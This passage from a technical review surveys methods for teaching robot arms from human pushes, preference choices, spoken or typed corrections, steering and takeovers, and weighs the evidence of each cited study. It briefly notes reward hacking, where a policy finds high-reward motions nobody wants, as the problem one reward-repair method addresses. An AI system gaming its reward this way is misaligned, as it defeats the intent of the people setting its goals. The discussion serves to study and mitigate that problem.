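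The method can still mistake a missing feature for a known one. If the passport lies right next to the laptop, a push straight away from the passport is also an efficient push away from the laptop, and β will be high. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the robot has many features, because some combination of them will explain almost any single push. The robot would need many different corrections to show that no combination explains them all.

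Because β measures how efficiently a person pushes, a beginner's clumsy push can look like one that the robot's features can't explain. The robot may then ignore the correction even though it has the right feature to learn from it.

### Fitting a reward to choices

A person who can't or shouldn't touch the robot can watch two motions and choose the better one. To learn from these choices, the software needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

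P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two motions. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either motion. The larger the difference, the more consistently the person should choose the motion with the higher reward.

In the earlier coffee example, the reward function without a laptop penalty gives the straight route 8 points and the detour 7, so the model predicts only a 27 percent chance that the owner will prefer the detour. With a penalty of 5 points for passing over the laptop, the straight route earns 3 points and the chance rises to 98 percent. If the owner chooses the detour, the function with the penalty therefore explains that choice much better.

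To fit a reward function, the software minimises

loss = −log P(the person's actual choice)

over all the comparisons. In the example, adding the penalty reduces the loss from 1.31 to 0.02. The reward function is often a neural network, and the software adjusts its parameters until it predicts the choices well. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the new reward. The retrained policy may find motions that earn a high reward but that nobody wants, so the person compares some of its new motions and the process repeats.

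A push is similar to a comparison in which the person prefers the pushed path to the original. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one small step towards a lower loss changes the weights by

α × (1 − P) × [Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)]

where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This is the rule for pushes with the extra factor 1 − P, so a choice that the model already expected changes little. With the two paths in the table, the weights would move from (0, −1) to (0.53, −0.74). The cost of long paths falls here too, because choosing the longer path doesn't show which of its features the person liked.

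People also make mistakes, and may choose a motion that only looks successful. A policy trained to maximise a reward fitted to wrong answers learns those mistakes.

### Using a crowd's answers only to explore

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, avoid this by keeping people's answers out of policy training. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), is for tasks in which the robot must reach a goal state, such as an arrangement of stacked blocks. People see two states the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal. The software uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into an estimated distance d from each state to the goal.

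The robot then picks a state it has already reached, returns to it and explores from there with random actions. The probability of picking a state is proportional to e^(−αd), where d is the state's estimated distance and α now sets how much the robot relies on the estimates. If two states have estimated distances of 1 and 2 and α is 1, the robot picks the closer one 73 percent of the time and the farther one 27 percent of the time, so a wrong estimate doesn't stop it from exploring from the farther one.

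The policy learns from the robot's own recordings through hindsight relabelling. If the robot was heading for one state but ended up in another, the recording still shows how to reach the second state, so the software adds it to the training data as a correct example for that state. Wrong answers from people can send the robot to unhelpful places and slow its learning, but they don't change what counts as a correct example. When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to simulated answers, learning took longer but still succeeded.

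The researchers also collected answers from 109 people in 13 countries, whom they describe as non-experts. Participants ranged in age from 18 to over 65 and had varied educational backgrounds. Each was suggested to give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average, and together they gave 2,678. A simulated robot learned a kitchen task better from these answers than from computer-generated ones or from 1,670 answers given by four people. This is some evidence that variety among annotators does no harm, but the larger group also gave 60 percent more answers.

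On a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, HuGE learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 answers over 20 hours of training, and learned a drawing task with 150 answers over six hours. Both policies started from five demonstrations. Torne and colleagues show examples of the goals the robot reached, but in their main account they don't give success rates for these tasks or identify who gave the answers. The crowd result therefore applies to a simulator, and it is unclear how much the physical robot learned from beginners.

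HuGE also doesn't allow some of the corrections that a push does. A person's answers help the robot find a way to the goal but don't change which ways are acceptable. If the coffee arm reaches the far side of the desk by passing over the laptop, hindsight relabelling treats that route as a correct example. An owner who wants a different route still has to change the reward, the goal or the policy in some other way.

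### Repairing a reward that is mostly right

Fitting a new reward function from scratch wastes effort if the old one has only a single fault. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's function and add a learned correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g

Preference-Based Reward Repair trains a policy on the current reward. The person then chooses between motions from this policy and motions from a reference policy, such as an older one. The software adjusts g, retrains the policy and repeats the comparison.

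In the coffee example, if the reference policy takes the detour and the owner prefers it, the software could account for the choice by adding 5 points to the detour or by subtracting 5 from the straight route. Adding points to the detour could teach the arm to take long routes even on an empty desk. The method therefore favours subtracting points from the rejected motion, by penalising any correction to the preferred one. Where the original reward already agrees with the person's choice, the method penalises corrections to both motions.

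These penalties suit reward functions that reward bad behaviour too highly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common fault. They weaken the penalties over time so that the software can also repair other faults. Without any penalties, performance was worse and less stable, and the repaired function rewarded the reference policy's poor actions too highly.

The tests covered four simulated problems: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Over three training runs each, the method matched or outperformed every alternative by the end. After only two updates, it was clearly ahead in all but the traffic problem. It worked even with a random reference policy. In the insulin problem, however, training the policy on the repaired reward for much longer made the policy worse.

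The researchers simulated all the preference labels by sampling them from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. The simulated people therefore chose as the software assumed they would, although the researchers also ran tests with more noise. Each label compared two complete runs of 100 to 5,760 steps, and a real person might struggle to judge the longer ones.

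None of the four simulated problems involved a robot arm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues that adds a learned correction to an existing reward and improved results on robotic manipulation tasks. That method uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and no reference policy, and it performed worse than Preference-Based Reward Repair on the four problems.

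## How do spoken or typed corrections change what a robot has learned?

When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the software has to infer why. The sentence "keep the cup away from the laptop" gives the reason, but not how far away the cup should stay or what the arm's motors should do. In van Waveren and colleagues' kitchen study, the researchers converted people's sentences into shields by hand. Newer systems use neural networks to convert a sentence into an instruction, a change to the reward or a piece of stored advice, depending on the system.

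None of the systems described here corrects a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Yell At Your Robot and CorrectVLA correct policies trained by imitation. QuickLAP and FLEX change a reward function, and a planner then finds the motion that scores best under it. MEMO guides a language model that writes code for the robot. QuickLAP and FLEX come closest, because a robot could also use their rewards for reinforcement learning, but their experiments didn't include this.

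### The sentence as an instruction

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) split the policy in two. The low-level policy turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the bag", into motor commands. The high-level policy looks at recent images and chooses a new instruction every four seconds. Both learned from recordings in which operators said what they were about to do and then did it by remote control.

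A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives a correction. A correction such as "Keep the cup away from the laptop" temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction to the low-level policy. The software stores the sentence with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption, to allow for the person's reaction time. It later retrains the high-level policy on the original recordings and the stored corrections. This is similar to HG-DAgger, except that the policy learns to copy the person's sentences instead of their steering. After retraining, the high-level policy is more likely to give the same instruction when the cup approaches a laptop.

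A verbal correction does not change the low-level policy, so it helps only if the arm has already learned a matching movement. Shi and colleagues therefore had operators watch early versions of the policy, note which corrections they wished they could give, and record movements for them.

They tested the system on a two-armed robot that packed a bag, made trail mix and wiped gummy bears off a plate. Before any corrections, it packed all three items in none of 20 trials. Spoken corrections raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points while people were giving them, depending on the task and the stage. After retraining, the robot did 15 to 45 points better than before without help. (The paper's introduction words these gains as rises "from 15% to 50%" and "from 15% to 45%", which makes them look like starting and final success rates.)

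The speakers had no background in computer science or robotics research. But the operators who recorded the demonstrations by remote control fit the same description, so the speakers may have been among them and known this robot well.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, as the high-level policy. It often made mistakes about where things were, and once gave a command to lower the gripper when it was already touching the table. Later systems rely much more on language models, both to interpret corrections and to plan.

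One of these systems, CorrectVLA, corrects a VLA without changing its parameters (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026, *What Can One Sentence Fix?*). A language model turns a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds that movement to the robot's own actions. To use it on the coffee arm, the owner would have to say something like "move left more from 1 to 2 seconds". The arm would then swerve at the same moment on every trip, wherever the laptop was.

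CorrectVLA can help when the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far or not far enough. This was the problem in only 22 to 23 percent of the instructions that two VLAs failed to carry out in simulation. In most of the others, the robot misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object.

Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, then gave it one sentence of correction per series of ten trials. In each of two conditions, this raised its success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. But the movement a correction adds can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. In a simulated microwave task, it fixed five of nine failures but caused eight of 41 successful attempts to fail. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the results don't show whether beginners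 could judge the size and timing of the added movement.

### The sentence as a change to the reward

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, have the person push and speak at the same time. QuickLAP extends the method that updates reward weights from a push. A language model first marks which features of the reward the sentence is about. A second query to the model suggests a change to each weight and gives a confidence m between 0 and 1. For a marked feature, the software combines the two sources like this, leaving out small constants:

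change = (s × change from push + change from sentence) / (s + 1)
s = (1 − m)² / (αm²)

Here α is the step size for pushes. In the earlier example, where α was 5, a push alone raised the laptop weight by 1.0 but also weakened the penalty on long paths. If the owner also says "keep the cup away from the laptop", the model should mark only the laptop feature, which leaves the penalty on long paths almost unchanged.

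Suppose the model suggests raising the laptop weight by 0.4:

m = 0.9: s = 0.0025, change = 0.40
m = 0.2: s = 3.2, change = 0.86

When the model is confident, the new weights depend almost entirely on the sentence; otherwise, they stay close to what the push alone would have produced. The planner uses the new weights from then on, so the arm also avoids laptops on later trips. In the user studies, processing a correction took roughly three to six seconds, so the arm might already have carried the coffee over the laptop by then.

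Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP reduces the error in the learned weights by over 70 percent. This holds for two of their four simulated driving scenes, where the error was 70 and 87 percent lower than with pushes alone. It was 23 and 35 percent lower in the other two scenes, and 56 percent lower in a simulated robot-arm task. Software supplied both the pushes and the sentences in these tests.

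The researchers also had 15 people, whom they describe as non-experts, correct a simulated car using a steering wheel, pedals and speech. Each person tried QuickLAP, physical corrections alone, and a version that updated the weights from language alone, although its language model still received information about the physical correction. The researchers showed participants how the car should learn to drive.

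QuickLAP produced significantly lower error than physical corrections alone (p = 0.040) and the language-only version (p = 0.015). People found it more understandable than physical corrections alone (p = 0.023) and more collaborative (p = 0.029), and ranked it above both alternatives. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. The paper shows the error values only in a chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge precisely.

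In simulation, the language-only version had done about as well as QuickLAP. Real people often gave less direct instructions, such as "move to the right lane", which did not neatly match one of the car's features. One person said "stay away" while steering towards an obstacle, and QuickLAP balanced the two signals well enough to avoid learning the wrong preference. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone but no coin. These are individual cases, and the researchers did not measure how often QuickLAP handles contradictions correctly.

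### The sentence as a new feature

Like the method for pushes, QuickLAP can't add a missing feature, such as distance from a passport. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FLEX, which lets typed corrections change the list of features itself.

FLEX uses the language model GPT-4o to make three kinds of edit. The first, ADD, checks whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, the model proposes a new feature, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it.

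GENERALIZE infers the purpose behind the correction and widens features to fit that purpose. Objects in the robot's scene description have labels, such as "metal" and "electronic" for the laptop. If the purpose is to protect electronics, the software can replace the laptop feature with one that covers everything labelled "electronic". MASK then removes features that the model classifies as irrelevant.

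The sentence determines only which features the reward includes. The software finds their weights from demonstrations, by assuming that people are more likely to demonstrate paths with a higher reward:

P(path) ∝ e^(θ · Φ(path))

Φ lists the path's features and θ lists their weights, as in the push method. Someone must therefore still show the robot what to do, and a correction such as "stay even further away from the laptop" does not increase the weight on the laptop feature.

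Lee and colleagues tested FLEX on sequences of five corrections, with different objects on the table each time. In the coffee sequence, the person first sees only a bowl, wrongly thinks it matters, and types "Go near the bowl". When a laptop appears, they tell the robot not to spill on it. In the third scene, the bowl overlaps the laptop, so moving the cup near the bowl conflicts with keeping it away from the laptop until the person tells the robot to ignore the bowl.

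Next, a phone overlaps the laptop. The arm avoids both, so the person sees no problem, although the reward still doesn't include the phone. When the laptop is gone in the last scene, the arm no longer avoids the phone. The person objects, and FLEX widens the laptop feature to cover all electronics.

The researchers compared FLEX with three simpler methods, all of which got worse as corrections accumulated. ALGAE could only add features, so it could not remove the bowl. Mask-From-Exhaustive started with a long list of features and could only remove them. In the third method, the language model generated a complete new list in one step.

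According to Lee and colleagues, these methods added irrelevant features, failed to broaden earlier ones, and fitted the latest scene too closely. Irrelevant features cause trouble because the robot has only a few demonstrations to learn each feature's weight from. If the bowl and laptop are on opposite sides of the desk, a path that avoids the laptop also passes near the bowl. The robot may then learn that the person prefers it to be near the bowl, and it will follow the bowl when someone moves it.

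When the researchers tested each kind of FLEX edit separately, 4 to 9 percent of the results were wrong. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong edit, though a later correction may repair it.

Twelve people from a university also typed corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and Mask-From-Exhaustive. Five reported little or no familiarity with robots. After a ten-minute tutorial, they watched a simulated arm's current motion and the motion it was supposed to make, then typed a correction. They did this five times for each method. They rated FLEX significantly better than ALGAE at performing the task, understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly better than Mask-From-Exhaustive only at understanding their intentions. The study doesn't show how well people can describe their own preferences, because the researchers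 chose the preferences in advance.

Participants did not correct the physical arm, because some of the simpler methods made it move erratically. The researchers later learned the reward from the typed corrections together with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real Franka arm. By the end of the sequences, FLEX had learned the intended reward, while the simpler methods again got worse. FLEX could therefore learn from the wording of real corrections, but the study did not test whether a novice could correct a physical arm and watch it improve.

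### The sentence as reusable advice

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system that stores corrections as text. A vision-language model divides a task into steps and writes code for each one. When the coffee arm's owner says "keep the cup away from the laptop", the model rephrases the comment, and the software files it under the current action and objects, such as "carry", "cup" and "laptop". The model may also extract a more general rule and store it separately, for use in any task.

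Before a new step, the software compares the planned action and objects with those of the stored entries:

relevance = (λ₁ × action similarity + λ₂ × object similarity) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The model uses the most relevant entries to write new code, so advice about carrying a cup could also affect how the robot carries a glass.

MEMO also stores code from successful steps, after replacing fixed values such as an object's position with variables. In the background, the model groups comments about the same action and objects, merges those that overlap, and removes those that conflict with code that worked. If the robot carries coffee over a laptop and nobody objects at the time, the software might count the trip as a success, store its code, and later discard the owner's complaint because it conflicts with that code.

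Twenty people from the Virginia Tech community, seven of them without robotics experience, gave the system 224 comments on 20 simulated tasks. The first round of all 20 tasks took 13 participants, each in a 30-minute session. The second round took four participants and the third took three. The robot apparently needed less help with tasks it had already received comments on.

Christie and colleagues then tested MEMO on five new tasks in simulation, such as pouring a can and closing a bottle. It succeeded 78 percent of the time without further comments, compared with 42 percent when it kept the comments but did not group and condense them. Two other methods scored 28 and 40 percent. One had no stored feedback and the other only stored and retrieved comments, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which score belongs to which method.

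Condensing showed the clearest benefit when the robot had to pour a can. The robot succeeded 100 percent of the time with condensing and 40 percent without it, because the software retrieved irrelevant advice from the uncondensed collection. FLEX addresses a similar problem with irrelevant features. In both systems, more corrections can make the robot perform worse unless the software also removes old ones.

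On a real arm, MEMO used the comments from simulation and succeeded in 88 percent of attempts at the same five tasks. A person could also give up to five new comments during each attempt, and gave 1.5 on average. The paper's table lists 84 percent success and 2.2 comments for the version without condensing. With five attempts per task, the success rates differ by one attempt out of 25. Christie and colleagues do not identify who gave the new comments, so the real-arm result is not clear evidence about beginners.

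### Vague sentences, new scenes and hidden misunderstandings

| System | What happens to a vague sentence | Does the change carry over to a new scene? | What could a person inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yell At Your Robot | The low-level policy acts on it immediately | If the scene resembles the recordings | The next instruction, in words |
| CorrectVLA | A language model converts it into a direction, size and time | Only if the same error occurs at about the same time | The added movement |
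| QuickLAP | The push counts for more | If the existing features still describe what matters | The features and their weights |
| FLEX | A language model picks the likeliest meaning | If the robot recognises and labels the objects | The list of features |
| MEMO | A language model rephrases it using the current step | If the software retrieves the right advice | The stored advice and code |

QuickLAP provides the clearest measurements of how vague wording affects learning. Averaged over the four simulated driving scenes, the error was 0.51 with physical corrections alone, 0.28 when "Be careful" accompanied them, and 0.17 when "Steer clear of the cone" did. Even a vague sentence therefore helped, but vague sentences led to much larger errors when the researchers withheld information about the physical correction from the language model.

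FLEX has no physical push to help it interpret a correction. It prompts its language model to choose only the most likely object when a correction could refer to several. "Keep the cup away from that" might therefore add a feature for the phone when the owner meant the laptop, with no record that the model was unsure. As described in their papers, none of the five systems asks what the person meant when a correction is unclear.

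MEMO has the strongest evidence that corrections carry over to new situations, because its simulated tests used entirely new tasks. FLEX was tested with new arrangements of objects. FLEX's language model works best with widely shared preferences. For example, most people who protect a laptop from coffee would probably also protect a phone. An owner who wants the arm to avoid one old laptop but not the others may have to correct the model's assumption that every laptop needs protecting.

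A person watching the robot may not notice such an assumption. In the FLEX sequence, the arm's motion looked correct, but it avoided the phone only because the laptop was in the same place. The feature list would have revealed the mistake, but participants in the study saw only the robot's current motion and the intended one. The people who taught QuickLAP and MEMO also judged the robot by how it moved.

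## Can a person redirect a robot without retraining it?

When a person tells Shi and colleagues' bag-packing robot to move left, it responds immediately, and any retraining happens later. Redirecting a robot during a task without changing its policy's parameters is called steering. Steering would suit a home robot because few owners could retrain a neural network.

*Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the assumption behind steering: the policy can already produce suitable actions but has trouble selecting them. If the coffee arm has learned both the straight route and the detour around the laptop, its owner only has to influence which one it takes.

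### Pointing, sketching and nudging

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework from MIT and the chip maker NVIDIA that works best with diffusion policies. These policies learn by imitation and generate a stretch of motion from random noise. A network removes a little of the noise at a time, in up to 100 steps, until a smooth path remains. Different noise can lead to a different path, so the arm may go straight on one run and take the detour on the next.

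The person can click on an object in the camera image, sketch a path, or nudge the arm. For a click, a depth camera finds the object's position in space, and the software scores each path by its average distance from that position, with lower scores being better. A path with three points 30, 20 and 10 centimetres from a bowl scores 20. For a sketch, the software adds up the distances between each point on the path and the matching point on the sketch. A nudge replaces the first few steps of the path without any scoring, and the policy continues from wherever the arm ends up.

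The simplest way to use a score is to generate a batch of paths with the policy and pick the one that scores highest. The robot then follows a path its own policy produced, but ranking can't help if none of the paths goes where the person wants.

Guided diffusion uses the score earlier, while the path is still forming. Leaving out some scaling factors, each step is

new path = old path − step size × (noise estimate + β × gradient of the score) + fresh noise

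Subtracting the noise estimate moves the path towards motions the policy has learned, and subtracting the gradient moves it towards the person's input. β sets how strongly the input affects the path.

The trouble with this method is that it roughly adds the policy's preferences to the person's, when it should multiply them. Suppose the owner sketches a line around the laptop that accidentally runs into a lamp:

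| Route | Policy's probability | Fit with the sketch | Chance if added | Chance if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0.70 | 0.05 | 37.5% | 25% |
| Detour that misses the lamp | 0.30 | 0.35 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Along the sketch, into the lamp | 0 | 0.60 | 30% | 0% |

Multiplication excludes routes the policy would never take and favours the nearest route it would take. Wang and colleagues approximate this with stochastic sampling, which repeats the guided step several times at each noise level.

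One test of these methods used a simulated maze and 100 sketches, some of which went through walls. Without steering, 1 percent of the diffusion policy's paths hit a wall. Guided diffusion raised this to 6 percent, while stochastic sampling kept it at 1 percent and followed the sketches slightly more closely. A second type of policy produced nearly the same path every time, so ranking its paths made no difference. Dragging the simulated robot to a new starting point raised this policy's collision rate from 16 to 35 percent. How well a person can steer a robot therefore depends partly on its type of policy, which an owner could not easily check.

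On the project's web page, Wang and colleagues also show sketches that repel the robot instead of attracting it. The coffee arm's owner could use one to mark the laptop as something to avoid.

### What the 21 percent compares

According to MIT News' *Robotic helper making mistakes?* (2025), a framework for redirecting a robot without retraining it had a success rate 21 percent higher than that of a method without human intervention. That figure comes from a test in a toy kitchen with a real robot arm, whose policy was trained on 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting one in a sink. A person watched the arm begin a randomly chosen skill, such as reaching for the bowl, and tried to switch it to a different one.

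| Steering | Did what the person wanted | Succeeded at what it did | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Pointing, guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Pointing, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Nudging | 89% | 37% | 30% |

The 21 percent is a gain of 21 percentage points, from 34 percent when the robot picks its next skill at random to 55 percent when a person steers it with a click. The kitchen experiment did not compare steering with a full takeover or with retraining.

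The table also shows the central trade-off in steering, which is that getting the robot to attempt what the person wants can make it more likely to fail. When the unsteered robot happened to attempt what the person wanted, it succeeded 89 percent of the time (34 out of 38). That rate fell to 77 percent with pointing and stochastic sampling, and to 34 percent with nudging. Nudging got the robot to attempt the right thing most often, but it led to fewer good outcomes than leaving the robot alone. A nudge can move the arm to a position that the demonstrations didn't cover, where the policy may fumble the grasp.

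Nudging was unreliable in the researchers' tests, although MIT News recommends it in its headline. It may still be the most direct way to specify what the user intends, as Wang says in the article. The researchers tested nudges only by overwriting the robot's path, so a gentler way of using them might do better.

A block-stacking test in simulation suggests one way to reduce the trade-off. The person sketched a path in virtual reality towards the block the robot should move next. Ranking never caused a failure, but the robot went for the right block only 33 percent of the time. When the sketch guided every denoising step, the robot chose the right block 86 percent of the time but completed only 15 percent of its moves. When the sketch guided only the first half of the steps, the robot chose the right block 83 percent of the time and completed 84 percent of its moves, and it successfully moved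 the right block in 67 percent of trials. The early steps determine roughly where the robot's path goes and the later ones its details, so the person could choose the block and leave the grasp to the policy.

None of this shows that a beginner can steer a robot. Wang and colleagues left a user study to future work, and they don't report who did the steering or how many kitchen trials they ran. A photo caption in the MIT News article says the system lets laypeople correct a robot easily, but the experiments did not test this.

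Speed is another limitation. Wang and colleagues say their sampling requires a lot of computation, and repeating each step four times, as they did in the maze, roughly quadruples it. *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, a more recent paper on steering, also criticises existing methods for responding too slowly to avoid obstacles.

### Drafting a motion with a second model

Ranking can't find a detour that the policy has never learned. Guided diffusion can bend a path into a new shape, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can follow it. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having a separate model propose the motion.

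The user marks a target point on the camera image, draws a line on it, or gives a rough direction in words. A small vision-language-action model turns this into a draft of the arm's next movements. Zou and colleagues trained the model on 500 recordings of the same robot moving without a set task. For each recording, software worked out which point, line or direction would have led to the motion that followed, then distorted that input slightly because people point and draw imprecisely.

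The robot's main policy then refines the draft. The software mixes in some noise,

mixture = (1 − w) × draft + w × noise

and the policy removes it again. At w = 0 the robot follows the draft exactly, and at w = 1 the policy ignores it. The software raises w each time the policy plans a new stretch of motion. With w at 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, for example, a line around the laptop would dominate at first, and the policy would gradually take over again.

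In practice the shift is less even than it looks from these numbers, because just a few denoising steps can change the draft a great deal. Zou and colleagues therefore replace part of the random noise with noise they calculate by running the policy's denoising backwards from the draft. This keeps the result closer to what the person asked for.

They tested the system on a real arm that could put a slice of bread into a pot or either side of a toaster. All three policies had learned by imitation from demonstrations that used the same instruction for every target, so only the steering specified where the bread should go.

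| Policy | Task progress without steering | With steering, by target | Corrections per attempt | Corrections the arm followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 72–90% | 2.4–3.0 | 99% |
| Diffusion policy | 47% | 58–71% | 3.5–4.8 | 97% |
| FastWAM | 46% | 52–62% | 2.7–3.2 | 100% |

In the last column, a correction counts as followed if the arm moved the way the person indicated. FastWAM followed every correction but completed only 52 to 62 percent of the task on average. Steering can bring the bread to the toaster, but the robot still has to fit it into the slot.

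RoboPrompt is one of the few steering systems that newcomers have tried on a physical robot. After a five-minute introduction, six volunteers who had never used it each made five attempts at inserting bread, with π0.5 as the policy. Their task progress was comparable to that of experienced users and well above that of the robot alone. Experienced users intervened less often, which Zou and colleagues attribute to these users knowing the policy well enough to prevent failures instead of recovering from them.

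This result is encouraging, but it comes from 30 attempts at one task. The paper charts the results without exact figures and does not report how many experienced users took part. Zou and colleagues conclude that RoboPrompt works for non-experts, but the volunteers only had to be new to this system, so they could have been robotics students.

### Sliders on a policy trained by reinforcement learning

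The policies in both of these frameworks learned from demonstrations. *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) introduces ACORD (Adjustable Control Of RL Dynamics), a method for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The designer picks a few features of the robot's behaviour, such as its speed, and each gets a slider that runs from 0 to 1. The slider settings are part of the policy's input, so moving a slider changes what the robot does without changing the policy's parameters.

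The policy learns what the sliders mean through its reward:

reward = a large penalty, if the robot fails
reward = a smaller penalty, if it makes no progress
reward = average of −log |D(g) − k|, otherwise

Here k is a slider's setting, g is the measured feature, and D is a second network that predicts the setting from the feature. Suppose the slider for the height of the coffee cup is set to 0.8. The reward is 2.3 if the arm carries the cup at a height from which D predicts 0.7, but only 0.7 if D predicts 0.3. The policy therefore gets the highest reward by making each setting easy to predict from the feature. D's training also penalises a narrow range of predictions, to give each slider as much effect as possible.

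The software changes ACORD's slider settings at random about twice per practice attempt, so the policy learns to cope when a slider moves partway through a task. Nudging, by contrast, can put the arm somewhere unfamiliar to the policy. Sheidlower, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions*, describe that danger for a user who controls some of a robot's movements while an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy controls the rest. The user may move the robot into what the policy treats as a failure, and the robot then behaves in ways the user doesn't expect. But ACORD's sliders have to be there from the start of training, so an owner can't add one to a finished policy.

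In the user study, a robot arm painted over the outlines of a heart and a house while people adjusted the height and angle of its brush. The researchers recruited 24 people and excluded one who had ignored the robot and given uniform answers. Participants rated their programming skill at 2.9 out of 10 on average. Eleven had interacted with robots before, including three with significant expertise, so the group was mostly non-expert.

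Each person tried the sliders, a hand-held controller with automatic assistance, and a choice of six fixed styles. With the sliders, 82 percent agreed that they had control over the robot, compared with 73 percent for the controller and 30 percent for the fixed styles. Participants clearly preferred the sliders to the fixed styles but had no clear preference between the sliders and the controller. The fixed styles were much less mentally demanding.

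Most of this concerns taste, since there is no correct way to paint a heart. The one real fault was that the brush's bristles dragged, which shifted the fixed-style paintings away from the outline. People using the sliders or the controller covered more of the outline, apparently because they could compensate for the drag. Once the researchers corrected for the shift, the fixed styles traced the shapes most accurately, followed by the sliders.

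Like learning from pushes, ACORD can't help if the designer left out the relevant feature. Sheidlower and colleagues tested only two sliders at a time and warn that many could be hard to use.

### The next run

Steering doesn't change the policy, so an owner who clicks on the right bowl today may have to click on it again tomorrow. A slider setting can persist, but it then affects the robot everywhere, including at desks without a laptop.

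In the MIT News article, Wang suggests storing the corrections and training on them later, but the kitchen experiment didn't include this. Zou and colleagues retrained their policies on an equal mix of steered runs and the original demonstrations. They report that after two or three rounds, π0.5's average success rate on three tasks had risen by 15.5 percent, and people intervened 1.60 times per attempt, down from 2.86. On the bread task, averaged over the three policies, success rose by 21.3 percent and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47. The paper doesn't identify who steered these runs, so it's unclear whether the gains came from the first-time users' steering.

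Even successful steered runs can make poor training data, because the arm may hesitate, take a long way round or open and close its gripper repeatedly. Zou and colleagues therefore keep only runs that resemble an expert demonstration and don't take much longer. With 20 successful runs per task, retraining on runs selected this way led to more progress on all three tasks than retraining on randomly chosen ones. Retraining on the random runs also made the arm's motion more jittery. The filter suits an owner who wants the robot to do what the experts showed it, only more reliably. If the owner corrected the robot by steering it along a detour that no expert had demonstrated, the filter might discard those runs.

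## How good are the takeovers people give, and can a robot learn from poor ones?

Methods that learn from takeovers depend on how people behave. HG-DAgger needs a person who steers well, while RLIF needs one who steps in at the right moments. Researchers have mostly developed these methods with simulated people, because training with real people is slow and expensive.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks with HIL-SERL. Each person supervised one training run per task, watching two camera views, and could take over at any time with a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs came to about 200,000 steps, and people steered for roughly 40,000 of them.

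The participants already knew how to steer robots remotely, so the results do not measure how non-experts perform. The researchers also made steering easier than usual by not requiring participants to rotate the robot's hand. They only had to move the hand and open or close its gripper.

### When people stepped in

For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and estimated its action values, Q\*(s, a), and state values, V\*(s). The robot's actions compared almost equally well with the reference policy's actions whether or not anyone took over. If people had been reacting to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have had lower values when people took over.

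What did differ was the robot's progress over the previous k steps:

progress = V\*(now) − V\*(k steps ago)

People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen. The coffee arm's owner might therefore ignore the one movement that turns the arm the wrong way and react only after the arm has made no progress for a while.

This is evidence against MILE's model, in which the decision to take over depends only on the current state. It also affects RLIF, which penalises the step just before a takeover. If the arm turned the wrong way five steps before that and γ is 0.9, the wrong turn gets a value of −0.59, while the harmless last step gets −1. The robot learns to avoid both, but it learns to avoid the harmless step more strongly.

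Stalled progress explains only part of people's timing. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated person who is more likely to take over when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. They tested its predictions on human data that they had not used to fit it:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Real takeovers it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 61% |
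| The current action is bad | 11% | 45% |
| Random | 8% | 8% |

The best-fitting threshold was −0.158, so the value had to fall noticeably. With γ at 0.99, a robot ten steps from its goal would have to slip back to about 29 steps away. The fitted rule therefore describes a robot losing ground better than one that has merely stopped making progress.

The participants' instructions may have contributed to the result. According to the paper, they intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which would be unsurprising if the researchers had asked them to.

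### How well people steered

The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so at the low end, a person's individual movements were hardly better than the ones they replaced.

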